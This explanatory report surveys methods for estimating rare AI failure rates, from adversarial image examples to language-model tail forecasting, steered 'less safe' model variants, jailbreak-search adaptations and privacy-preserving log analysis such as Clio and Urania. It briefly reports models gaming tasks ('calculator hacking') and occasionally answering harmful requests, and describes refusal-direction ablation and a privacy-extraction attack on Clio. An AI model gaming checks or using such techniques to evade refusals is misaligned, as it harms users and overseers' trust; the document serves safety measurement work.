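An image classifier that does well on test photos may misclassify one of them after a change too small for a person to notice. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example. Finding one shows that the classifier can fail, but its users may never send it such an image.

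Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning*, propose looking for "operational" adversarial examples, which are relatively likely to turn up in use. This requirement is stricter than realism, since a realistic photo may show something the classifier will hardly ever encounter. They cite IBM faults that each took 5,000 years of use to cause an error, and argue that testers with a limited budget shouldn't spend it on similarly rare faults in classifiers.

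The paper proposes a repeated testing process but does not test it. Testers estimate the operational profile and pick starting images that are both common in use and likely to lead to failures. They search near those images for natural-looking ones that the classifier gets wrong. They then retrain the classifier on these failures, measure its reliability and start again.

For the measuring step, the group developed a method that resembles the partition testing of the 1980s. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers*, divide all possible inputs into small cells. In real sets of images, pictures of different things are always at least some minimum distance apart, so if the cells are small enough, everything in one cell should have the same correct label. For each cell, testers estimate two numbers: the probability that an input in use falls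 into the cell, and the share of inputs in the cell that the classifier gets wrong. The failure rate is

F = Σ (probability of the cell in use) × (share of the cell misclassified).

If a cell receives 1 in 1,000 inputs and the classifier gets 2% of those wrong, the cell adds 0.002 percentage points to the overall error rate. Testers can run as many tests as they like in a suspicious cell without distorting that rate, because each cell is weighted by its share of use.

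Zhao and colleagues estimate that share by placing a smooth bump over each recorded input and adding up the bumps, so that places with many recorded inputs get a high probability. They estimate the share of errors by running the classifier on random points in the cell. They tried this on three sets of points in a square and on two standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photos).

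| Data | Error on ordinary test set | Average error over cells | Error weighted by use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points from an industrial challenge | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| Sparse artificial points | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
| Dense artificial points | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |
| MNIST | 2.35% | 10.7% | 3.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.53% | 23.8% | 23.4% |

Weighting makes a large difference for MNIST, where the classifier's weak spots are mostly in cells that rarely occur in real use. In the industrial challenge, it raises the estimated error rate because mistakes cluster near the middle of the square, where inputs are common.

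The estimates for the sets of points look too low, though. Zhao and colleagues assume that their data represent real use. If so, the error on an ordinary test set estimates the same failure rate, but for the sparse points that error is nearly ten times the weighted estimate. One likely reason is that many cells contain no recorded point, so nobody knows their correct label. For these cells, the method treats the label that the classifier gives most often as correct, so it counts a cell as perfect even if the classifier gets the entire cell wrong. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption for a classifier that performs very badly in some regions. The gap is much smaller for the dense points, which fits this explanation.

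The confidence bounds also look too tight. For the industrial challenge, the published 97.5% upper bound is 0.4899%, barely above the estimate of 0.4891%. The calculation seems to use the variance where the formula calls for its square root, which would give a bound of about 0.88%. (The published variances may instead be mislabelled standard deviations, in which case the bound is correct.)

### Too many cells

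The square needed 62,500 cells, but an MNIST image has 784 pixels, and even if each pixel could only be black or white, there would be about 10²³⁶ possible images. Zhao and colleagues therefore used a neural network to compress each MNIST image to 8 numbers and each CIFAR-10 image to 16, and divided the compressed space into cells. Cutting each of 16 numbers into ten ranges would still give 10¹⁶ cells, so they tested only the most heavily used ones, 170,000 for MNIST and 23,000 for CIFAR-10. At the speeds they report, this takes about 20 hours of computing for MNIST and 43 for CIFAR-10. They give no confidence bounds for either result.

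A tester can assume that the classifier always fails in the untested cells. If the tested cells cover 99% of use, the estimated failure rate is then at least 1%, even for a perfect classifier. That is far too high for a safety-critical system. Assuming instead that the classifier does about as well in the untested cells as in the tested ones gives a lower estimate, but this assumption may be wrong for unusual inputs, which testers know least about.

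Testers also have to decide how likely each input within a cell is. Zhao and colleagues treat all small changes to an image as equally likely. Real photos vary in more orderly ways, for example when the light changes, so random changes may fool a classifier more or less often than real ones do.

The group later connected the method to the safety of whole machines in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021). They start with a safety target for a vehicle, work out how often its classifier can be wrong while still meeting that target, and compare this limit with the cell-based estimate. They tried this on simulated underwater vehicles and a real ground vehicle. They also argue that measuring the share of nearby inputs that cause an error is more useful than knowing whether any exist, because every practical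 application accepts some risk and a classifier will very rarely be perfect everywhere.

Zhao and colleagues describe a method by Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo that avoids estimating a probability for every possible image. It draws images from a fixed collection of operational data, favouring those the classifier will probably get wrong. Its estimate of the error rate is still unbiased because the testers know how likely they were to pick each image. But it tests only images already in the collection, so it can't assign a weight to a newly made adversarial example.

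### Why prompts are harder

A red team that writes a new prompt for a chatbot has the same difficulty. To convert its results into a usage-weighted failure rate, it would need the probability that a user sends that prompt, which nobody can compute. Testers can sample some kinds of logged conversation more heavily than others and correct for the imbalance because they set the sampling rates, but the red team's prompt probably isn't in the logs.

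If a prompt doesn't appear in 100 million logged conversations, we can conclude from the rule of three only that it probably makes up less than 3 in 100 million. It may be too rare to matter by itself, but if there are a million different prompts like it, each with a probability of 1 in 100 million, together they make up 1% of traffic.

In driving, the Michigan team could count how often people take each of 33 actions in similar positions. Chatbot users can write anything, and most long conversations happen only once, so their frequency can't be estimated by counting. A language model trained on the logs could assign a probability to any new prompt by multiplying its probabilities for the successive words, but small errors multiply too. If it overestimates each word's probability by 10%, its estimate for a 50-word prompt will be more than 100 times too high. The errors are likely to be worst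 for prompts that resemble little in the logs, including many attacks.

Attackers also change what they send when a defence works, as Littlewood and colleagues pointed out, whereas drivers who cut in on a driverless car usually aren't trying to make it crash. Zhao and colleagues leave deliberate attacks out of their work on classifiers because it is "hard to model and predict attackers' behaviours by a distribution". Importance sampling is easier to use on a language model's replies than on its prompts, because a developer can compute exactly how likely the model is to write any given reply.

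## Estimating language-model failures too rare to sample

Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous reply in one conversation out of 10 million. A developer who tests a random million conversations has a 90% chance of seeing no such reply. But if the released chatbot handles 100 million conversations a day, it will give about ten dangerous replies a day.

Increasing the sample size helps only slowly. The developer needs 30 million conversations for a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once, and about a billion to estimate its rate with a relative standard error of 10%.

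Researchers have tried to learn more from each test by using information that a count of failures omits, such as how close the model came to failing.

### Rare inputs and rare outputs

A usage-weighted failure rate of 1 in 10 million can come about in very different ways:

- One conversation in 10 million contains a prompt that always makes the model fail. The input is rare.
- Every conversation has a 1 in 10 million chance of going wrong. The output is rare.
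- One conversation in 1,000 contains a prompt that makes the model fail once in 10,000 replies. Both are fairly rare.

A random sample of traffic can't show whether a rare failure comes from one prompt that always triggers it, a tiny risk shared by every prompt, or a mix of the two, but the difference matters for security. If one prompt always works, a user who finds it can post it online, and the developer can block it. If every prompt carries the same tiny risk, there is no particular prompt to post or block. In the mixed case, where only certain prompts work and only rarely, an attacker with the right prompt needs about 10,000 tries, which a simple program can make.

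Testers can find a rare output by running the same prompt a million times, but they have to try different prompts to find a rare input.

### Extrapolating from the ten most dangerous prompts

The forecasting method of Jones and colleagues deals with both. It relies on the fact that two prompts the model has just refused may have very different elicitation probabilities, perhaps 1 in 100 for one and 1 in a billion for the other. The method has five steps:

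1. Draw a small set of m prompts from the distribution expected in use, and measure the elicitation probability q of each.
2. Convert each q into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln q), which rises as q rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores. About k out of every m prompts score at least as high as the kth-highest.
4. Fit a straight line to these ten points, ln(share of prompts scoring at least ψ) = aψ + b. The slope a is negative because fewer prompts reach higher scores.
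5. To forecast the worst of n prompts, set the share to 1/n, solve for the score and convert it back into a probability.

The last step gives

ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a, and q(n) = e^(−e^(−ψ(n))).

(The published formula for ψ(n) has the wrong sign in front of b.)

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with extreme events such as record floods. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in a big sample follow one of three families of distributions. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel family, for which the line in step 4 becomes straight at high scores. They justify this choice partly by analogy with how language models improve with more training, so the main evidence for it is how well the forecasts work.

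As an invented example, suppose a tester measures 1,000 prompts and the fitted line has a = −8 and b = −27.92.

| Number of prompts | Elicitation probability of the worst one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 10,000 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 2,400 |
| 1 million | 1 in 340 |
| 10 million | 1 in 79 |

The first two rows describe prompts the tester has measured, and the rest are extrapolated. As powers of ten, the probabilities have exponents of −8, −6, −4.5, −3.4, −2.5 and −1.9, so each tenfold increase in the number of prompts shrinks the exponent by a quarter. Even with a thousand replies to every prompt in the test, the tester would probably never see a failure. Yet the forecast is that some user among 10 million will send a prompt that fails about once in 79 replies.

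A probability of 1 in 100 million is too small to measure by counting replies. Jones and colleagues instead picked one sentence that would count as a failure and used a single run of the model to calculate, token by token, how likely it was to write that sentence (a token is a word or part of a word). This calculation misses the many other sentences in which a model can give away the same information.

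### How good the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude trained to be helpful without refusing wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 of these prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They did this for two Claude models and their base models.

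Forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about 50-fold. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by more than a thousandfold on average. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude.

The forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the bell curve. Jones and colleagues consider a method unbiased if its forecasts are too low 50% of the time. Even a tester who knew the exact score reached by one prompt in n would underestimate the worst of n prompts 63% of the time, because at least one prompt exceeds that score with probability 1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ. The method therefore tends to overestimate the danger, which is the safer mistake for a developer.

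In a smaller and more realistic test, the researchers sampled 100 to 500 replies to each prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key term. The average error fell to 0.17 orders of magnitude, or about 1.5-fold. But this test could only measure failures common enough to appear in a few hundred replies, so it gives little evidence about much rarer ones.

All these forecasts assume that the test prompts and the prompts in use come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the distributions differ, and they note that attackers may adapt their prompts to the model. Suppose one user in a million knows a trick that works half the time. In the example above, the worst of a million prompts would then probably have an elicitation probability of about 1 in 2, instead of the forecast 1 in 340. A test of 1,000 prompts would almost certainly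 not include the trick, so the ten highest scores would not reflect it.

The experiments also extrapolated by a factor of at most about 1,000. Going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion real ones means extrapolating by a factor of a million. Jones and colleagues expect this to work, but checking it would take a billion prompts.

### Sampling from a less safe version of the model

Testers don't need the fixed-sentence shortcut if they can measure low elicitation probabilities with little compute. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) does this with importance sampling on the model's replies.

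They first showed that testing one reply per request can miss many harmful answers. They sent 313 harmful requests, with no attempt at trickery, to five fairly small open models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next token, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When they sampled 10,000 replies to each request, it answered 74% harmfully at least once. The share rose from 1.0% to 27% for Phi-4 and from 0.3% to 18% for Olmo-3-7B. Qwen2.5-7B also started at 1.6% but reached only 64%, a difference from Llama that one reply per request would have missed.

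Some of that rise may come from mistakes by the grader, a small language model. If it wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 harmless replies, it would flag at least one reply to 63% of requests even if the tested model never gave a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such graders make mistakes. The 74% figure is therefore less certain than the finding that models sometimes answer requests they nearly always refuse.

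To measure these probabilities with fewer replies, the researchers make a less safe variant of the model without retraining it. They average the original model's internal activations on 128 harmful requests and on 128 harmless ones, and the difference between the averages gives a direction associated with refusing. Weakening the activations along that direction makes the model refuse less. They then sample replies from this variant and weight each harmful one by how likely the original model was to write it, divided by how likely the variant was.

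Suppose the original model begins its reply to some request with "Sure" once in 5,000 times, and half of those replies are harmful, so the elicitation probability is 1 in 10,000. The variant begins with "Sure" half the time and then continues as the original would. Out of 500 replies from the variant, about 125 are harmful, and each has a weight of (1/5,000)/(1/2), or 0.0004. The estimate is 125 × 0.0004/500, which is 1 in 10,000. With 500 replies from the original, the tester would have had only a 5% chance of seeing a harmful one.

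Real variants differ from the original at every token, and the ratios multiply, so the weights of long replies can vary enormously. Angell and colleagues limit this by having the variant write only the first part of a reply before the original takes over. They can also mix some of the original's probabilities into each of the variant's choices, so that every reply the original could give remains possible. They choose the settings by searching on 10% of the requests. A less safe variant produces more harmful replies, but those replies are less like the original's, so the best setting balances the two effects.

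Using 10 to 20 times fewer replies, the method produced estimates that matched those from plain sampling. The reference values came from 10,000 replies per request, so they can't confirm probabilities much below 1 in 10,000. The comparison also left out requests whose reference value was zero. For one request to Phi-4, the method estimated a probability of 5 in a trillion, which is too low to check by sampling.

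### How much the wording matters

Because their measurement took less compute, Angell and colleagues could test how rewording a request affects the elicitation probability. They had another model, Grok-3, reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to get around any safeguards. The probability often changed by several orders of magnitude.

One request was for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. Phi-4's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer was about 1 in a million for the original wording and 19% for the rewording with the highest estimate. For Qwen2.5-7B, the chance rose from 1 in 5,000 to 45%. Picking the highest of 25 uncertain estimates exaggerates such differences somewhat. But when the researchers sampled ordinary replies to the rewordings with the highest estimates, harmful answers appeared sooner.

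A very low probability for one wording is therefore poor evidence that the topic is safe. A developer needs estimates for many wordings, weighted by how often people use them. Angell and colleagues used 30% of the rewordings to predict the worst cases among the remaining 70%, with good results. But they split the rewordings at random, so most requests appeared in both groups, and predicting the worst cases for new requests would be harder.

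### Failures the variant doesn't reproduce

A less safe variant may fail in different ways from the original. Suppose the original agrees to a harmful request immediately in 1 reply in a million, and first refuses but then answers anyway in 10 replies in a million. A variant that rarely refuses will almost never write a refusal followed by an answer. A tester who samples a few thousand of the variant's replies will probably see only immediate agreement, and so estimate the original's failure rate at 1 in a million when it is really 11 in a million.

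In theory the estimate is still right on average, because a refusal followed by an answer would get a huge weight if it appeared. In a sample of ordinary size it doesn't appear, and the weights the tester sees are misleadingly steady. Yang, Mittal and colleagues treat this as the central difficulty in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026). They train the variant by adjusting the model's parameters, rewarding it for a score related to the failure and penalising it for concentrating on a few ways of failing.

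Yang and colleagues tested this on more than 300 rare events in GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, both tiny by current standards. For events with probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, such as a particular token appearing in the output, the method used over 800 times less computing on average than plain sampling, including training. On GPT-2, with 128 samples per estimate, 95% of estimates for such events were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. They chose events whose true probabilities they could establish independently, which they could not have done for a harmful plan or a deleted database. They also warn that the weights seen in training "cannot certify coverage" of failures that never appeared.

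*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes estimating how often rare outputs occur from exploring what they look like. Sampling from a variant does some of both, since the tester gets examples of harmful replies as well as a rate. If the variant never refuses before answering, the examples won't include that pattern either.

Another way to use a less safe variant is to blend it with the original. The tester mixes the two models' logits, the raw scores from which a model calculates its next-token probabilities, at each token and measures the failure rate as the original's share increases. If the failure rate is 10% when the original's share is 40%, 1% at 60% and 0.1% at 80%, extending the trend to 100% gives 1 in 10,000 for the original alone. On harmful requests to one small open model, this method needed up to 30 times fewer replies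 than plain sampling to identify the requests that the model would occasionally answer. However, the trend may not hold all the way to 100%, and mixing in more of the variant won't make a failure more common if the variant doesn't share it.

### Searching for rare inputs without losing the rate

Sampling from a variant measures one prompt at a time. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) instead varied the inputs to small models that always give the same output to the same input. They asked how often a random input would make such a model choose a particular next token.

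Wu and Hilton used artificial inputs, such as strings of English words drawn independently of each other, so they could calculate the exact probability of any input. This removes the main obstacle to importance sampling on prompts. They point out that any red-teaming method can then be used to estimate a failure rate, and they adapted a well-known jailbreaking algorithm to do so. They tested their methods on models with one, two and four layers, using about 65,000 runs per estimate. They measured the true probabilities, which were between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000, by running the models on more than 4 billion random inputs.

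Importance sampling gave the best estimates, but it works only if the search finds an input that causes the failure. Wu and Hilton also tested a method that doesn't need such an input. They recorded the model's final activations on random inputs, split each activation into two uncorrelated parts, and recombined parts from different inputs. With n inputs, this gives n² artificial activations, some of which may produce the target token even if no real input in the sample did. This method's estimates were more accurate than plain sampling but less accurate than importance sampling.

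Researchers have a good theoretical reason to keep trying to estimate the probability of rare failures. A cryptographic hash function turns any input into a practically unpredictable string of digits. Finding an input that produces one particular string is practically impossible, but the probability that a random input produces it is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. Likewise, a language model could have a failure that no search would find but whose probability researchers could estimate from the model's internals.

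Most outsiders can't see a commercial model's internals. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents RareTrap, a method that uses only the model's replies. The researchers used it to look for prompts that produce replies of at least 20,000 tokens, which waste money and computing power. RareTrap starts with 1,000 random prompts and keeps the 100 with the longest replies. It varies these to produce a new set of prompts whose replies are all at least as long as the shortest reply among those 100, keeps the tenth with the longest replies, and repeats the process.

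With Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the longest tenth of replies had at least 878 tokens. The next two rounds raised this threshold to 1,719 and then 8,118 tokens. In the last set, 33.5% of replies reached 20,000 tokens, so the estimated probability of a reply that long was 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 1 in 3,000. The estimate took 3,700 prompts. GPT-5.4, at its highest effort setting, reached 20,000 tokens on 1.3% of prompts.

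Eshra and colleagues stress that these rates don't apply to real use. RareTrap builds its prompts by choosing tokens at random with the help of a small language model, and switching to a different small model changed some estimates by up to two orders of magnitude. The method also works only for failures that come in degrees. A reply of 8,000 tokens is partway to 20,000, but it is less obvious what counts as halfway to a jailbreak.

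In *SCARCE*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) looked for such an intermediate measure inside a safety grader. They ran each reply through the grader and scored how close its internal activations were to the region where known jailbreaks lie. An automated attacker generated the attacks, which succeeded 5% to 25% of the time, depending on the turn. To get a rate for all users, they multiplied the rate under attack by an assumed share of attackers, such as 1 in 1,000.

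The researchers' estimates differed from the reference rates by 2.6% on average, but the reference rates were themselves uncertain by about 28%. The failures were also rare almost entirely because the researchers assumed a small share of attackers. The attacks succeeded 5% to 25% of the time, which is easy to measure by plain sampling, and the researchers calculated the reference rates by multiplying this measured success rate by the assumed share. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the method can find failures that are rare even among attacks. With a different style of attack, the error was about 42%, and it fell to 2.9% after the researchers recalibrated the method on labelled examples.

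### What access each method needs

None of these methods has been tried on a random sample of real usage.

| Method | What it covers | Access needed | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tail extrapolation (Jones and colleagues) | Rare inputs and rare outputs | Token probabilities, or many replies per prompt | Prompts written by a model |
| Steered variant (Angell and colleagues) | Rare outputs | Model weights | Standard harmful requests, rewordings and leading questions |
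| Trained variant (Yang and colleagues) | Rare outputs | Model weights | Artificial events in two small models |
| Blending logits | Rare outputs | Logits of the model and a less safe variant | Standard harmful requests |
| Input search and activation extrapolation (Wu and Hilton) | Rare inputs | Gradients or activations | Random strings of tokens |
| RareTrap (Eshra and colleagues) | Mainly rare inputs | Replies only | Artificial prompts |
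| SCARCE (Wang and colleagues) | Rare inputs, given the share of attackers | Replies, a grader's activations and labelled jailbreaks | Automated attacks |

A developer with access to logs could start tail extrapolation from real conversations, and Jones and colleagues suggest using past traffic or a small beta test. The result would be hard to check because an ordinary prompt's risk of failure is too small to measure by plain sampling. Angell and colleagues chose prompts with a noticeable risk of failure so that they could make this comparison.

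### Optimising for failures instead

A tester could skip the estimate and run software that keeps changing a prompt until the model fails, or fine-tune the model until it shows the behaviour. Jones and colleagues argue that such a search can find failures too rare to come up in use, such as one that requires a long string of meaningless characters. They say it can also miss failures that users will run into, because it covered the wrong kind of input or stopped at a mediocre prompt when a much better one existed.

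Search software can find a string that makes a language model fail but that no ordinary user will type by chance. This is a much more serious problem when estimating accidental failures than when estimating failures under attack, because an attacker can run the same software and use the string every day.

The second problem affects forecasting too, because a forecast can fail to account for a trick that none of the test prompts use. Jones and colleagues accept that their method also depends on assumptions about what the test will generalise to, and they suggest weighing these against the assumptions behind optimised search.

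They also used forecasts to direct a search. A red team with a fixed budget could have a cheap model write many attack prompts or a more expensive one write fewer. Forecasts based on a small trial of each option were right about which was better in 63% of 223 comparisons, against 54% for always choosing the model that won more often. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

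## Privacy limits on logs, and what outsiders can measure without them

A failure rate from logs covers only the conversations that the developer is allowed to analyse. User settings, customer contracts and the law limit which ones it can use, and outside researchers usually can't see any of the conversations.

### Conversations missing from the sample

In OpenAI's replay study, Williams and colleagues used only ChatGPT conversations from people who let the company use their data to improve its models. They left out Temporary Chats, employees' conversations, and all traffic from ChatGPT Enterprise, the Codex coding agent and the API, which other companies use to build OpenAI's models into their own products. (The replay of staff coding tasks was a separate experiment.) They also dropped conversations with file attachments, which their software couldn't handle.

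Models may well fail at a different rate in the missing conversations. Someone might open a temporary chat because the subject is sensitive, and an attached file can contain instructions planted by an attacker. Comparing the forecast and real rates can't reveal such a difference, because Williams and colleagues left the same kinds of conversation out of both.

Suppose a share u of all traffic is unseen, and the rest fails at rate r. If the unseen part fails at rate s, the true rate is (1 − u)r + us. Without any assumption, s could be anything from 0 to 1, so the true rate lies between

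(1 − u)r and (1 − u)r + u.

The table shows what this means if the visible traffic fails 10 times per 100,000 requests.

| Unseen share of traffic | True rate per 100,000, with no assumption | True rate if unseen traffic fails at most 5 times as often |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 to 110 | about 10 |
| 10% | 9 to 10,009 | 9 to 14 |
| 30% | 7 to 30,007 | 7 to 22 |

Collecting more visible conversations doesn't narrow these ranges, because they reflect unseen traffic rather than sampling error. Even when only one request in 1,000 is unseen, the true rate could be 11 times the measured one. Any useful estimate for all traffic therefore depends on an assumption about the unseen part, such as the factor of five in the last column. A developer should state that assumption and give a reason for it, or claim a rate only for the traffic it sampled. Williams and colleagues limit their claim in this second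 way, describing their rates as most representative of the filtered traffic.

Developers also change the conversations they keep. OpenAI automatically removed account identifiers and identifying details before its analysis. This protects users, and testers can still measure the failure rate per reply almost as well. But if nothing else links one person's conversations, a tester can't tell whether ten failures happened to ten people or to one, and can't follow a delusion that builds up over several chats. Replacing a name or an address with a placeholder might also change how the candidate model replies.

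### Counting without reading

A developer can study more of its traffic by having software analyse conversations that no person reads. Anthropic built Clio for this (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). A language model first answers a question about each conversation, such as what the user wanted done, and omits private details. Clio then groups similar answers into clusters, and a model writes a title and summary for each cluster. Clio discards clusters with too few conversations or accounts, and another model removes any summary that still contains private information.

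Clio put 94% of about 19,500 synthetic conversations with known topics in the right broad category. An audit of its output from 5,000 real conversations found no cluster containing private information. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

Minimum cluster sizes almost inevitably remove rare harms from the results. Suppose an analyst samples 250,000 conversations, grades one reply in each, and drops any cluster with fewer than 50 conversations. A behaviour then has to occur at least 20 times per 100,000 replies to be likely to appear. GPT-5.4's measured rate of helping with violent wrongdoing was 15.9 per 100,000, which would give about 40 cases, too few to keep the cluster. Ten of the 20 categories in OpenAI's replay study had rates below 20 per 100,000. Requiring a minimum number of accounts per cluster also hides harms that affect a few people many times.

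Readers can conclude more from a missing result when the analyst asked about a specific behaviour. If the analyst asked whether each reply helped with violence and withheld the count because it was under 50, the reader knows that the graders flagged fewer than 50 replies. If the analyst only asked for clusters of whatever came up, the reader doesn't learn that the missing behaviour exists, and some of its cases may be in a larger cluster with a vaguer title.

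Tamkin and colleagues accept that Clio can't pick out rare behaviour that may do great harm, such as a single case of extreme misuse. For its own safety investigations, Anthropic switches off the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace results to accounts. In this mode, Clio revealed a network of automated accounts producing search-engine spam, although no individual conversation broke the rules. It also revealed groups of conversations that Anthropic's safety classifiers were missing. In one cluster of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes, the classifiers had flagged only 31% of conversations. The privacy limits therefore restrict outsiders much more than the developer.

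### Outside researchers with aggregate access

In 2026, Anthropic let three outside groups, from Stanford, Oxford and METR, design their own studies using Clio, now renamed Anthropic Insights. Each study covered about 250,000 conversations from April and May. The researchers wrote questions, Claude answered them for every conversation, and the researchers received only totals and cluster descriptions. They studied how people work with Claude, how users feel while using it and how much time it saves programmers. The Stanford group found that in more than half of conversations, people gave Claude consequential work, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. This finding helps describe Claude's operational profile, but none of the three studies was designed to measure how often Claude breaks its rules.

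The same tool's clusters would be a poor way to measure that. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) strongly recommends against treating them as precise measurements of how often a behaviour occurs. If researchers ask what Claude did wrong in each conversation, Claude will find something wrong in every one. The prompt that names clusters is slightly biased towards names that clearly describe harm, so a correct answer without caveats can be labelled "overconfidence". Two runs on the same data also produce different clusters. Anthropic advises researchers to measure prevalence with fixed categories, including one for "nothing notable", and to use the clusters only to see what each category contains.

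Before handing over the results, Anthropic removed or altered between 1.8% and 3.3% of the clusters in each study. It shared most descriptions of misuse but withheld those that explained how users had got around its safeguards. This is a reasonable precaution, but security researchers would want to see those clusters.

Clio's protections also depend on language models following instructions, so they don't guarantee privacy. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) extracted private details from a local copy of Clio in tests with synthetic target conversations. Anthropic considers such an attack possible but impractical on its live system, and privacy experts at Imperial College London who audited the data it released could not identify any user. Annamalai and colleagues don't think the audit rules out their attack. Anthropic plans to substantially raise the minimum number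 of users per cluster, which will protect users better but also hide more of the rare harms.

### Adding noise on purpose

Differential privacy does offer a mathematical guarantee. An analysis has this property if adding or removing any one conversation barely changes the probability of any result. In symbols, for two sets of conversations x and x′ that differ by one conversation, and any set of possible results E,

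Pr[result from x is in E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[result from x′ is in E] + δ.

A smaller ε gives stronger protection. Apart from the small allowance δ, including a conversation can make a result at most 2.7 times as likely when ε = 1, and at most 1.04 times as likely when ε = 0.04.

The usual way to protect a count is to add a random number to it, drawn so that larger errors are exponentially less likely. If each user can add at most one to the count, the standard deviation of this noise is about 1.4/ε, or 1.4 events at ε = 1.

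OpenAI's worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was about 2 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies, when the real rate was about 35. If a developer published such counts with ε = 1, from 100,000 users with one reply each, the added noise of 1.4 would make almost no difference to a count of 35, which already has chance variation of about 6. But a true count of 2 would come out as zero or less about 10% of the time, and a true count of zero would come out as 2 or more just as often. Readers could still tell from the noisy counts that the forecast was badly wrong, but not whether a failure as rare as 2 in 100,000 had doubled or disappeared.

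The noise grows when one person can affect several counts. If a user's reply could fall into all 20 categories and the developer wanted ε = 1 for the whole table, each count would need 20 times as much noise, or about 28 events. That would nearly hide the count of 35 too. A developer can avoid much of this noise by publishing fewer categories or by limiting how many categories each reply can count towards.

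*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's system of the same name for analysing conversations with this guarantee. The system finds cluster centres with a differentially private algorithm, adds noise to the cluster sizes and skips clusters whose noisy size is too small. For the remaining clusters, a language model chooses up to five keywords per conversation from a fixed list of about 200. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts and gives only the most frequent keywords to the model that writes the summary. That model never sees a conversation, so it can't leak one. But the list probably won't have a keyword for a new kind of failure.

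Liu and colleagues compared Urania's summaries with those from a simplified version of Clio that had no formal privacy guarantee. Urania's summaries covered 72% of the other system's topics at the weakest privacy setting and only 8% at the strongest. The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300. A modest first increase in privacy removed 11% of the summaries but 36% of the topic coverage. Liu and colleagues suspect that the clustering may systematically exclude some kinds of conversation, but they can't tell which from their tests. A language model asked to compare individual summaries still preferred Urania's 62% to 70% of the time, so a reader could find the output convincing without knowing how much was missing.

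The method works well for common behaviour. Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, used Urania on 2.1 million conversations in which people made or edited images with Google's Gemini. They kept the total ε across all their statistics at or below 0.04 and dropped clusters with fewer than 50 conversations. They could still report, for example, that nearly 80% of conversations about social media trends involved pictures of people. But the noise made precise comparisons impossible for some measures of how users worded their prompts.

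The guarantee in both Google papers covers a single conversation, not everything one person wrote. For someone with 50 conversations in the data, a guarantee of ε = 0.04 weakens to ε = 2, so including their conversations could make a result up to 7.4 times as likely. Protecting whole users to the same standard would require more noise or a limit on how many conversations each user can contribute. Liu and colleagues leave this as an open problem.

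### What European law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation limits how developers may use logs and how long they may keep them. Under Article 5, a company may collect personal data only for specified purposes, may not process it in ways incompatible with them, and may keep it in identifiable form only as long as those purposes require. Scientific research and statistics count as compatible purposes if the company applies suitable safeguards, so the regulation doesn't forbid estimating failure rates from logs. But the developer needs a lawful basis for the work, and it can't replay conversations it has had to delete.

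Anonymous data falls outside the regulation. Anthropic checks its data releases against three criteria from the European Data Protection Board's draft guidelines on anonymisation: nobody should be able to single out one person's record, match it to information held elsewhere, or draw a specific conclusion about that person. A reported failure rate of 35 in 100,000 replies easily meets these criteria, but the 35 transcripts might not, and an outsider would need them to check whether the grader was right.

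Some business customers sign zero-retention contracts, under which the developer agrees not to store their prompts and replies. Tamkin and colleagues report that Anthropic excludes trusted organisations with such agreements even when it uses Clio for safety investigations. The developer can't sample unstored conversations later. At most, it could grade replies as the model produces them and keep a running count, if the contract allows it.

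The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. They can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts wrote and the European Commission published on 10 July 2025. According to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

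The Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. Under the timetable in the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026, for instance by demanding information or recalling a model. SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) explains that models already on the market when the rules took effect have until 2027 to comply.

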